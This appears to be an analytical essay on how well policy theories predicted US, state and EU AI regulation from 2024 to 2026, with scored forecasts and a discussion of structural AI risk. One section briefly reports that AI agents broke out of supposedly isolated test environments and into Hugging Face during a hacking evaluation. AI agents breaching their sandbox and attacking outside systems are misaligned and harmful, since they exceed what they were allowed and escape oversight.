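Federal pressure, a form of coercion, had uneven effects. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the technology industry had asked for a veto. A veto threat had killed an earlier version in 2024. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026. By then the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports, but no court had ruled.

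Perhaps a letter from the White House works best on legislators of the president's own party, while states run by the other party need to be sued. That would be a useful conditional prediction, but it is drawn from four states, so it can't be tested on those same states. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the next session, so there will soon be another case to test it on. He may be in a stronger position, because he beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

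### A breach and a voluntary accord

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. On 29 September, eleven weeks after the breach, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

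Kingdon's theory seems to fit the summer of 2026 closely, but it would have fit a binding law as well as it fits the voluntary accord. The breach made a problem urgent, and a proposal was ready, since Trahan and Obernolte had published their draft in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act ten days after the breach. If Congress had passed the act in September, it would have been a textbook example of a policy window. The theory can also explain the accord, because the president opposed binding rules and so the window was only partly open. A forecaster who knew in July that a window was opening wouldn't have known whether to put the chance of a binding federal law by the end of the year at 10% or 60%.

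She could have committed herself in writing to counting a president's opposition as unfavourable politics, whatever the news. She would then have forecast no binding law, which would have been right so far but the same as the baseline's forecast.

The coalition framework gave a clearer answer, provided the forecaster used its implication that a government won't reverse the core of its own programme. Trump's programme since January 2025 had been to avoid binding federal rules on AI developers, and the accord kept to it. A forecaster could instead have used the framework to justify predicting binding rules, since a disaster inside the subsystem is one of its routes to major change. The two claims are compatible only because these routes are "necessary, but not sufficient" for major change.

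The accord may have had little to do with the breach. Between the two, OpenAI called for mandatory rules and Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The breach may still matter later. Lau and colleagues cite a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Historians will be able to explain either outcome in Congress in 2027, by tracing a binding law to July 2026 or by citing friction if none passes.

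### How the theories did

| Event | Status quo baseline | Punctuated equilibrium and windows | Coalition framework | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Right: no new law | Fits either outcome | Fits either outcome | No forecast for a single bill |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 | Wrong | Right: large change after a surge of attention | Fits either outcome | No forecast |
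| EU delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Depends on what counts as the status quo | Fits either outcome | Right: details changed, core survived | No forecast |
| Senate's 99–1 vote, July 2025 | Right | Right: Congress did nothing | Wrong about the allies | No forecast |
| Executive order, December 2025, and framework, March 2026 | Wrong about the order, right so far about Congress | Right that the losers would try another venue, with no date | Right that supporters would persist | Expected pressure to slow states; mixed result |
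| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Wrong | No forecast of which state | No forecast of which state | Right about Illinois, wrong about Utah |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026, after the July breach | Right: no binding rules | Fits either outcome | Right if one ignores the route through disasters | No forecast |

The cells marked "right" overstate how well the theories predicted events. With several claims to choose from, it is easy to find one that came true, and someone who didn't know the outcome might well have picked another. The coalition framework's best claim, that governments don't reverse their own programmes, also adds little to Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that significant change occurred 6% of the time when the White House defended the status quo. A forecaster could have used that figure after the breach without knowing anything about belief systems.

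Where the table has "fits either outcome", the theory may still be a true description. It just couldn't have changed the researcher's plans.

### Forecasts that people published in advance

Some people did forecast these events, mostly on prediction sites and without using any policy theory. The table gives the squared error of each forecast. A Brier score is the average of these errors.

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance given | Result | Squared error |
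|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 20 September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.053 |
| SB 1047 becomes law, using only the 15% veto rate | September 2024 | 85% | No | 0.723 |
| Congress passes substantive AI regulation by the end of 2025 | December 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Congress passes a pre-emption law by 3 January 2027 | November 2025 | 38% | None by 1 December 2026 | 0.144 if none |
| The same | March 2026 | 24% | None by 1 December 2026 | 0.058 if none |
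| New binding federal AI safety requirement in 2026 | May 2026 | 26% | The accord doesn't count | 0.068 if none |

The forecast for SB 1047 comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Nine days before the veto, the market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without one. This was much better than a forecast based on the veto rate alone, and the veto wasn't obvious at the time. *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles*, an analysis published on 18 September 2024, noted that Newsom had said the day before that he was still undecided.

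In the discussion thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, the original poster pointed to the 15% veto rate. Others replied that the bill was unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had denounced it, which one participant believed she had never done to a state bill by a California Democrat. They also argued that Newsom had national ambitions and little to gain by offending large technology companies. One participant put the chance of a veto at about 60%, and another at about 80%. They adjusted a base rate for the incentives of one person at a veto point, and nobody in the thread mentioned attention, belief systems or other states.

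The federal questions went differently. The 1% in December 2025 comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, where the consensus had hardly moved since July. It was an easy forecast with less than a month to go. The pre-emption figures come from Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which had only a handful of bettors. The figure for a safety requirement comes from Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. If nothing passes in the remaining weeks, someone who gave each of these a 5% chance will have had a squared error of 0.0025, far below the bettors' errors. The comparison is a little unfair, because the three forecasts are about the same Congress and so are nearly one forecast, and because 5% would have looked reckless if the White House had got its law.

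Most of the surviving published probabilities for the Senate's 99–1 vote date from after the vote, so they can't be scored as forecasts. But IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium* reports that Vice President JD Vance said in June 2025 that he didn't expect the moratorium to be in the final bill. He was right, and he was well placed to know. Bettors commenting on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* also expected it to fail, mainly because Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain. The Senate's parliamentarian then allowed the rewritten version, and it failed for another reason, so the bettors had predicted the outcome correctly but mostly relied on the wrong veto point.

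The boldest published forecast came from the State of AI report, an annual review of the field. In autumn 2025 it predicted that Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed the order within two months, as State of AI notes in its own assessment of the prediction, *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule. This was a point prediction of an event the baseline missed, but State of AI gave no probability, and an annual list of predictions will usually include some that come true.

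The forecast closest to policy theory was conditional. Drawing on lessons from earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote in September that Congress doesn't typically override state law without putting a federal rule in its place. It thought federal action was most likely when supporters of regulation could make a deal with an industry that feared a growing number of state laws more than any single federal one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, similarly argued late that year that any new moratorium would need substantive federal policy attached to have a realistic chance.

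Events since then have mostly matched the forecast. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed in December 2025, and the proposals that followed included duties for developers and had sponsors from both parties. No law has passed, however, so the forecast's claim about what makes success likely remains untested. The forecast resembles the coalition framework's route of negotiated agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment based it on past cases of pre-emption. It was also specific enough to help the researcher. In late 2025 she could have concluded from it that a ban on state rules without federal duties was unlikely to pass Congress, and that a federal bill with duties in it was the one to watch.

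The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, will test the theories without hindsight, because they now imply different forecasts. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members. They need 60 votes to end debate on most Senate bills, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto (67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes). So a binding federal law on AI developers needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Friction and the claim that governments don't reverse their own programmes both imply that no such law will pass while he is president. Kingdon's theory could support the opposite forecast, since a breach happened recently, a bill is already drafted, and voters say they care about the issue. Anyone who thinks the policy window is open could record a forecast now, with a probability and a date.

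## Do the theories' assumptions hold for structural AI risk?

Most fights over AI policy since 2023 have been about a particular bill, and several followed a public shock such as the release of ChatGPT or the break-in at Hugging Face. The researcher's finding about benefits agencies involves neither, since the agencies lose experienced caseworkers a few at a time and no legislature is about to vote on the problem. Political scientists developed their theories on subjects like nuclear power, air pollution and lotteries, each of which had an identifiable industry, regulator or law. Even the modest successes of those theories may not carry over to a problem like this one.

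### What each theory takes for granted

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith told analysts to follow a subsystem for a decade or more, because a shorter period isn't enough to tell a lasting coalition from a temporary alliance. No single subsystem covers structural AI risk as a whole. The caseworker problem alone falls under welfare policy, public employment, government purchasing and AI policy, each with its own committees and lobbyists. An organisation can be an ally in one of these areas and an opponent in another. A charity for disabled people might want a human official behind every refusal but also want the software, because it cuts the wait for payment from six weeks to two days.

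Welfare and public employment are old subsystems, though, with decades of testimony and recorded votes. An analyst could use the coalition framework there to predict which sides unions and budget officials will probably take on staffing. Structural AI risk in general doesn't meet the framework's requirement, but a part of it may if the researcher is willing to describe her finding as a staffing problem.

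The framework also assumes that somebody will pay to organise a coalition. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A software vendor could win or lose a contract, while each claimant's chance of a fair appeal some years from now falls only slightly, and most claimants don't know it.

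Punctuated equilibrium theory assumes that people can notice an issue and that its image can change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Kingdon observed that officials also notice problems through statistics, but the usual statistics may look fine. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the economy grows quickly and people stay fairly well off while losing their say in how it runs. They suggest new measures, such as AI's share of GDP or the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Nobody will notice a trend in these measures until someone has collected the data for several years.

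The lack of headlines doesn't rule out change by itself, since about half of the significant changes in the Washington lobbying study happened on issues of low or moderate salience. The image is probably the harder problem. Opponents of nuclear power had to persuade people that reactors were dangerous, while the researcher has to persuade them that software can make fewer mistakes than the old staff did and still leave the agency worse off.

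Diffusion models track adoptions, so they apply only to policies that one government can copy from another. Some of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose would qualify, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and a progressive tax on revenue from AI. Others, such as making institutions "more robust to human obsolescence", are goals rather than policies that a legislature could copy.

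They also warn that these remedies work badly if only a few countries adopt them, because business moves to the others. This is diffusion by competition, and it can stop a policy from spreading at all. Suppose ten rival states would each adopt a limit on automation as soon as three others had. None adopts first, so the adoption data look the same as if none wanted the limit. A model fitted to those data would predict no adoptions, even though three early adopters would be enough to get the other seven to adopt.

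### The measures that come closest

Governments have passed a few measures that bear on structural risk, nearly all of them about work.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" | Requires a person to corroborate a firing or disciplinary decision that rests primarily on an automated system | Signed September 2026, starts July 2027 |
| California SB 951 | Requires employers to say when automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff | Signed September 2026, starts January 2027 |
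| New York's LOADinG Act | Stops public employers from giving automated systems work that their staff now do | Passed in 2024, amended three times |
| New York's commission on AI and the workforce | Proposes new state policies | Proposals expected by the end of December 2026 |

SB 947, often called a ban on AI-only firing, requires a person to check an AI system's output against its underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Employers can't use output that turns out to be inaccurate or misleading. The law helps with structural risk in one way, because it binds every employer in the state, so a firm that keeps a human reviewer doesn't lose out to a Californian rival that doesn't. But it does nothing about rivals in Texas, and it covers only firing and discipline.

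The history of SB 947 closely resembles that of California's AI safety bill. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. He complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using harmless tools, according to HR Dive. SB 947, a narrower bill sponsored by the state's labour federation, passed the Senate 28–10 and the Assembly 53–14, according to Senator McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. A forecaster who had seen SB 1047 turn into SB 53 could have guessed in late 2025 that a narrower bill would succeed within a year. But the pattern rests on two cases and one governor, who leaves office in January, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

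New York's LOADinG Act is the closest thing to the researcher's caseworker rule. It began in June 2023 as an oversight bill requiring agencies to be open about their automated systems and accountable for them. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, legislators added job protections late, then repeatedly enacted the oversight provisions and repealed them before they took effect. The job protections grew to cover school districts, universities, counties and towns. An agency can't hand a duty to an automated system even if nobody loses a job or pay.

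The Manhattan Institute is a free-market think tank that dislikes the law, and its reading of how much the law forbids is probably the broadest available. The order of events is harder to dispute and fits Olson's argument well. Public-sector unions had members with jobs at stake, and their part of the law grew, while the part that served the public's interest in oversight had no comparable organisation behind it and disappeared. The researcher might get much of what she wants from such a law, but as a by-product of protecting jobs, and she could lose it if the unions traded it for higher pay.

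The commission cannot bind anyone. CBS News' *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations* (2026) covered its meeting with Governor Kathy Hochul in late September, and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) lists job placement, training, small businesses and job quality among the commission's likely subjects. Hochul had already halted new hyperscale data centres by executive order. Data centres have specific locations and face opposition from neighbours, which may be why they got a binding measure while the effect of AI on work got a commission.

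Displacement reporting has also reached Congress, where Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Reporting laws don't prevent layoffs, but they create the kind of statistic that Kingdon thought could put a problem on the agenda. Their weakness is that employers supply the figures. Under SB 951 a notice must state at the top that it is for a "technology displacement", and a company that wants to avoid the publicity can try to argue that it was restructuring anyway.

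This leaves a modeller with very little data. VCU RISE found that 94 of the 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024 dealt with effects on labour. At most 16 of those passed, because labour isn't on the list of the most common topics among passed bills, and the last topics on that list had 16 bills each. Some of the labour bills that passed only ordered studies. By the lenient rule of five outcomes per predictor, 16 laws would support only three predictors, and Parinandi and colleagues used 15.

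A simple base rate isn't much better. If someone collected 20 bills that really addressed structural risk and found that three had passed, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. The bills also wouldn't be independent. The two versions of California's bill on automated firing came from the same senator and campaign, so a modeller would have to decide whether to count them as a failure and a success or as one success that took two years.

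### Climate change and the banks

There are so few cases of structural AI risk that evidence has to come from older, slow-moving problems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, name climate policy and financial regulation among the fields that AI regulators could learn from. Policy developed very differently in those two fields.

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and newspapers covered his testimony widely. Congress didn't pass what most people would call a major climate law until the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, 34 years later. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit emissions, but it did not pass the Senate. Over those 34 years, attention rose and fell several times without a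 punctuation in federal policy.

Policy moved faster elsewhere. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the existing Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. About 30 states came to require utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewable sources, a rule simple enough for other states to copy. Both fit the theories fairly well, the ruling as a change of venue and the state requirements as diffusion.

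The 2022 law relied mostly on subsidies, so it had identifiable winners who, by Olson's argument, should have defended it. But in 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies, even though much of the money was going to districts whose representatives voted for the cuts. The unions that defend the LOADinG Act may therefore protect it less well than Olson's argument suggests.

One lesson from climate policy transfers to structural AI risk, which is that public attention to a slow problem can surge repeatedly without producing a national law, while courts and states act on smaller parts of it. Other lessons transfer badly. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, emissions are counted in tonnes, and the basic remedy of emitting less is easy to state. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring the loss of human control over institutions. Climate policy took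 34 years even with these advantages, so policy on structural AI risk could take longer, although one case can't establish that and AI is changing much faster than the climate did.

Systemic financial risk is the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system, even if each bank looks sound by itself. Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. One warning came in 1998, when Brooksley Born, head of the agency that regulates futures trading, asked whether the government should regulate derivatives that banks traded privately with one another. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

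The pressure on the banks was structural, much like the pressure on firms to automate. In July 2007 the chief executive of Citigroup, Charles Prince, said his bank had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated most of the derivatives that had concerned Born and set up a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system. That year, banking supervisors from many countries also agreed on common capital rules that each country could write into its own law.

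This is close to Kingdon's account, because the proposals had been around for years before the crisis made them urgent. It also shows how a reform can erode. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023.

The researcher should probably have a draft rule ready for a crisis. But legislators tend to respond to an accident by looking for the law that would have prevented it. The crash of 2008 came from the slow build-up that people had warned about, whereas a scandal at a benefits agency might not come from the build-up the researcher is warning about. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring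 algorithm. The government later opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. The register was a sensible response to a hidden and unfair algorithm, but it doesn't help an agency keep its experienced caseworkers.

A crash may also never come, or may come too late. *Dimensional Characterization* includes a pathway in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. After the 2008 crash, governments had the money, staff and authority to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment might damage these means of correcting course.

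### If states need their citizens less

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, structural risk is hard to regulate, and the way governments make policy will also change.

They argue that governments serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because states have needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they see this need as a reason that states extended political rights, and they trace much of public education to it too. Dictatorships also depend on people, since police officers and soldiers can refuse an order. They compare these states with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Rentier governments can do without much taxation and keep important groups loyal by handing out money, and their citizens have less influence.

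AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from them or their owners. With automated surveillance and weapons, governments would depend on fewer people who might refuse orders. Officials might rely on AI so heavily to draft and interpret laws that outsiders could no longer follow them. Elections could continue but matter less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it the "intelligence curse".

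The theories rest on facts about people, so past patterns of policymaking would then be a poor guide. A government whose AI systems can track every issue and rewrite regulations almost at once, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, would have much less of the friction on which punctuated equilibrium theory depends. The distribution of its budget changes should then look more like a bell curve, though the government might equally use its new capacity to make large, abrupt changes. The method that Jones and Baumgartner used could test this prediction over the next twenty years. The coalition framework would be weakened for a different reason. A union matters in a coalition largely because its members can stop work, and that threat is empty if the work goes on without them.

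The tax part of the argument is easier to examine because it uses numbers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) starts from the fact that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation shrinks the tax base relative to the economy. As a hypothetical example, a government might tax labour income at 30% and all other income at 15%. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century.

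| Labour's share of GDP | Revenue as a share of GDP | Part of revenue that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 75% |
| 40% | 21% | 57% |
| 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 18% |

At these rates, workers remain the main source of revenue until labour's share falls below a third. The government has a budget problem long before that, unless spending on public services also falls as a share of the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* treats the growth of that spending as the deciding assumption. Its falling share offsets the lost revenue if services stay fixed in real terms while the economy grows, but not if they grow with the economy. A state short of money could become keener to keep people in work. It would turn into something like a rentier state only after legislating heavier taxes on AI, which would have to go through the ordinary political process.

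*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that depends on this tax for its revenue is the kind of government the paper warns about. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue but point out that redistributing it through the state gives the state economic power over the people it pays.

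The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Gulf governments provide their citizens with public jobs and services, but those citizens have no way to replace the government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree. At best, the record suggests that states that start with strong institutions can keep them.

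Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes alone can give a group power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers in a state that still needs workers, so nobody has seen how much power votes give people when the state doesn't. That's a fair answer, but it means no existing evidence could settle the matter.

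Jedlička also expects policymaking to become less predictable, but because the public would become more active in politics, with movements and counter-movements. Kulveit and colleagues expect the public to matter less and less. Jedlička draws on the sociologists' point that people act on their interpretation of a situation, as when depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing cause it to fail. People may likewise react to what they expect AI to do, well before it does it. He calls the possible result a social singularity, a sudden break in social life that the approach of very advanced AI produces, whether or not the technology arrives.

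Neither change seems close enough to make a forecast for 2028 unreliable. Labour still earns most of the income, and unions could still get a bill through both houses in California in 2026. But the record of Congress since 1947 might be nearly useless for a forecast about 2045.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Kolt and colleagues argue for governing AI in a way that doesn't depend on good forecasts. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact, small changes can have large effects, and failures can spread from one part to another. Nobody can predict such a system in detail, so they recommend that regulators act early and on a large scale, even when evidence is incomplete, and revise rules constantly as information arrives.

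Their case for acting early is that if a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the cost of early rules grows by a steady amount each year. Suppose a harm does 1 unit of damage now and doubles every year, and a rule that prevents it costs 1 unit a year. After five years the harm has reached 32 units and the rule has cost 5, so the rule is worth having if there is at least a 16% chance that the harm is real. If the harm instead grows by 1 unit a year, it reaches only 6 units, and that chance must be above 83%.

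A lot depends on which curve a structural risk follows, and Kolt and colleagues concede that someone has to work this out for each setting. Caseworkers retire at a fairly steady rate, which looks more like the slower curve. The harm could speed up if one vendor sold the same system to thirty states, or if the last people able to train new staff left. Finding out which curve applies would probably help the researcher's case more than another estimate of how many staff have gone.

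Rules that officials can easily revise are also easy to remove. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which Kolt and colleagues list among the frameworks that officials could adapt. The obstacles that slow legislatures down also protect the laws they have passed, so supporters of a law that officials can revise every year have to defend it every year.

They also doubt that manual human oversight can keep up with AI used at scale, and suggest that automated oversight may become necessary. This counts against SB 947 and the caseworker rule if their purpose is to catch errors, but less so if it is to ensure people could take the work back.

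### The case for starting while the field is unsettled

Stix and Maas treat the newness of structural AI risk as an opportunity, although it has looked like a disadvantage so far. While a field is young, people can influence how others describe the problem and which tools they use. Later, interests and public perceptions harden, and early choices become difficult to undo.

Stix and Maas support this with cases from other technologies. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set standards for recombinant DNA, the combining of genes from different organisms, and their openness helped shape the policy debate. In the 1950s and 1960s scientists opposed to missile defences agreed on clear goals and stayed in contact with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler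 and Richard Smalley left the field with a crude public image, and they think the field missed a chance to influence policy.

Two successes and a failure, chosen to illustrate the point, don't show how often early organisers succeed. All three cases also involve experts dealing with a fairly specific technology. Still, the argument fits the theories' account of settled fields. One more person with a year's funding will hardly matter where a policy monopoly controls an issue or two coalitions have fought over it for twenty years, but she might in a field where nobody is yet in charge. The lack of control that makes outcomes in such a field hard to predict can also make them easier to influence.

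The LOADinG Act is evidence against relying on early framing alone. Its drafters were the first to frame the problem, as one of oversight, and the bill advanced with that framing for a year before the unions' framing replaced it. Being early helped less than having an organisation that was still involved when legislators negotiated the amendments.

Some framings are harder to dislodge because officials build them into forms and statistics. From January 2027 California will publish summaries of the layoffs that employers attribute to automation. Reporters and legislators will probably quote the totals, since few other official figures exist. The totals will count jobs, but no state counts the decisions that its own staff can no longer overrule. If the researcher wants legislators to consider those decisions, it would help to have someone count them before the layoff figures become the accepted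 measure of the problem.

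## What can the theories tell someone choosing actors and venues?

Some political scientists have tried to write advice for people in the researcher's position. In 2018 Christopher Weible and Paul Cairney edited a special issue of the journal *Policy & Politics*, later a book, in which specialists drew practical lessons from eight approaches. The eight include punctuated equilibrium theory, the coalition framework and Kingdon's theory of policy windows, but not diffusion. In *Introduction to the 2018 special issue on Practical Lessons from Policy Theories*, Weible and Cairney complained that scholars "assume, rather than demonstrate" that outsiders can make sense of their ideas.

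Their test was whether a wider audience could understand the research, and they wrote that scholars who failed it should reconsider the state of their field. But a reader who understands a piece of advice can still lose a year by following it.

### Advice from the theorists

Koski and Workman (2018), in *Drawing practical lessons from punctuated equilibrium theory*, offer five lessons, mostly for people who design government institutions. They warn that centralising decisions creates bottlenecks. They also warn that many venues give citizens more openings, but each venue has little attention to spare. They recommend building institutions that look for information, bundling related issues together, and noticing when separate parts of government report the same thing.

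The researcher can't redesign a legislature, but she can bundle her finding with an issue that a committee is more likely to take up. A committee that has no time for the skills of benefits caseworkers may find time for a hearing on backlogs or on the cost of a software contract, and her finding is relevant to both. Koski and Workman also start from the view that officials have too much information rather than too little. If that is right, another report won't achieve much, and she should look for a venue that is already working on something close to her subject. She can't identify that venue from the theory, but a committee's published calendar might help.

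The advice on coalitions is easier to use. *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter* (Weible and Ingold, 2018) suggests where to look for a coalition's members. For the caseworker rule, officials with authority would include a committee chair, the head of the benefits agency and the governor's budget director. Outsiders at hearings would include the public-sector union, disability charities and software vendors. Some people have influence through reputation alone, such as a retired agency head whose blog is widely read in the field.

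Weible and Ingold's last suggestion is to look for people who aren't yet involved but whom a decision would threaten or benefit. County hospitals might qualify, because they treat patients who can't pay after the state wrongly cuts off their insurance. An analyst who had looked for such people in Idaho would have had a fair chance of finding the bail companies. The same reasoning applies to opponents, since Weible and Ingold think people mobilise mainly against threats. A vendor that ignored the researcher's report may hire a lobbyist once the report leads to a bill.

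How much allies need to agree depends on how long she needs them. Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes "coalitions of convenience", temporary single-issue alliances whose members may not share many beliefs, as most useful for mobilising quickly. With funding for one year, she probably needs a coalition of this kind. But if the rule passes and somebody has to defend it in 2032, an alliance of hospitals and unions that agreed only on that rule may no longer exist.

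Even after more than 30 years of research and over 400 publications on their subject, Weible and Ingold say that political strategies don't always work, and that the best they can do is offer "ways of thinking about political engagement".

Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, comes closer to advice on choosing a venue. He thinks entrepreneurs can do more to create their own opportunities in a small subnational government, on an issue that attracts little attention and costs little. There they can often import a ready-made solution from elsewhere, whereas in Washington they have to spend a long time building support first. This conditional prediction favours a county or small state over Congress. The caseworker rule attracts little attention, but it probably doesn't meet the low-cost condition because staff are expensive.

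The best-known guide to diffusion is Shipan and Volden's 2012 article *Policy Diffusion*, which draws seven lessons for scholars and practitioners from many empirical studies. They warn against equating diffusion with neighbouring governments adopting similar policies, and argue that a policy's spread depends on the policy itself and on each government's politics and capabilities. They also note that diffusion isn't always beneficial, since governments can copy bad policies. The lesson about the policy itself is the most useful to the researcher because she controls the draft. A clause requiring one trained caseworker for every 500 open cases is easier for another state to copy and check than a duty to preserve human judgement.

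Cairney (2023) concedes the most in *Why Should Health Researchers Use Policy Theories*, which reviews public health researchers who turned the theories into a plan to reframe the problem, form alliances, and support entrepreneurs who can use windows of opportunity. Most policy theories, he writes, "are not designed for that purpose". Reframing can take decades, if it happens at all. Policy is spread over a huge number of subsystems, so an alliance in one may not reach the others. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and conditions outside their control explained most of what happened.

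Some theorists wouldn't regard this as a failing. In *From There to Here* (2012), the introduction to a special issue on punctuated equilibrium, Jones and Baumgartner argue that it matters most whether a theory stimulates further research, not whether it is right or wrong. That is a reasonable standard for a research field, but it doesn't help someone decide where to spend a year's salary.

### Has anyone tested the advice?

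Nobody seems to have compared people who followed any of these lessons with similar people who didn't. The advice rests on case histories and on the experience of those who give it. *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (Oliver and Cairney, 2019) condenses advice to academics into eight recommendations, including doing good research, making it readable, building relationships with policymakers, and being "entrepreneurial" or finding someone who is. According to a summary from UPEN, a British network of universities, most of this advice comes from prominent scientists looking back on their own careers. They are mostly white men in rich countries who could easily get meetings with policymakers. Less well-known researchers may have followed all eight recommendations without success, but their experience is less likely to be written up.

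FutureEd's *Science of Advocacy* (2019) summarises 40 years of academic studies for working advocates, but it opens with questions about recruiting supporters, keeping them engaged and coping when the politics shift. Those questions matter more to a membership organisation than to one person choosing a venue.

A few experiments have tested particular tactics. Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. So a briefing can change what officials do, even when they supposedly have too much information already. But a mayor can order the letters without asking anyone, and they bring in money, whereas the caseworker rule costs money and needs a legislature to pass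 it.

Experiments on lobbying legislators have had mixed results. Daniel Bergan reported in 2009 that an email campaign by advocacy groups made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for a smoke-free workplace bill. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no effect from lobbying in four experiments in two state legislatures. None of these researchers tested a lesson from policy theory, such as waiting for a policy window or choosing allies by their core beliefs.

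One reason is that campaigns rarely succeed. Even if a piece of advice doubled a campaign's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a very large effect, an experimenter would need about 435 campaigns that followed the advice and 435 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Earlier steps are easier to study. If the advice raised the chance of finding a legislative sponsor from 10% to 20%, about 200 campaigns in each group would be enough. A large foundation could run that experiment over several years by giving half its grantees a course in policy theory.

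### How well supported is each piece of advice?

| Advice or question | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who has authority to act | Supported | Statutes and agency rules usually settle it |
| Find the veto points | Supported | Bodies that need wide agreement change policy less often, though a blocked reform can return |
| Use windows that follow a calendar | Supported | Renewal and budget dates are public, but Congress can postpone a decision |
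| Expect most attempts to fail | Supported | About 84% of state AI bills failed, and 58 of 98 lobbying issues saw no change in four years |
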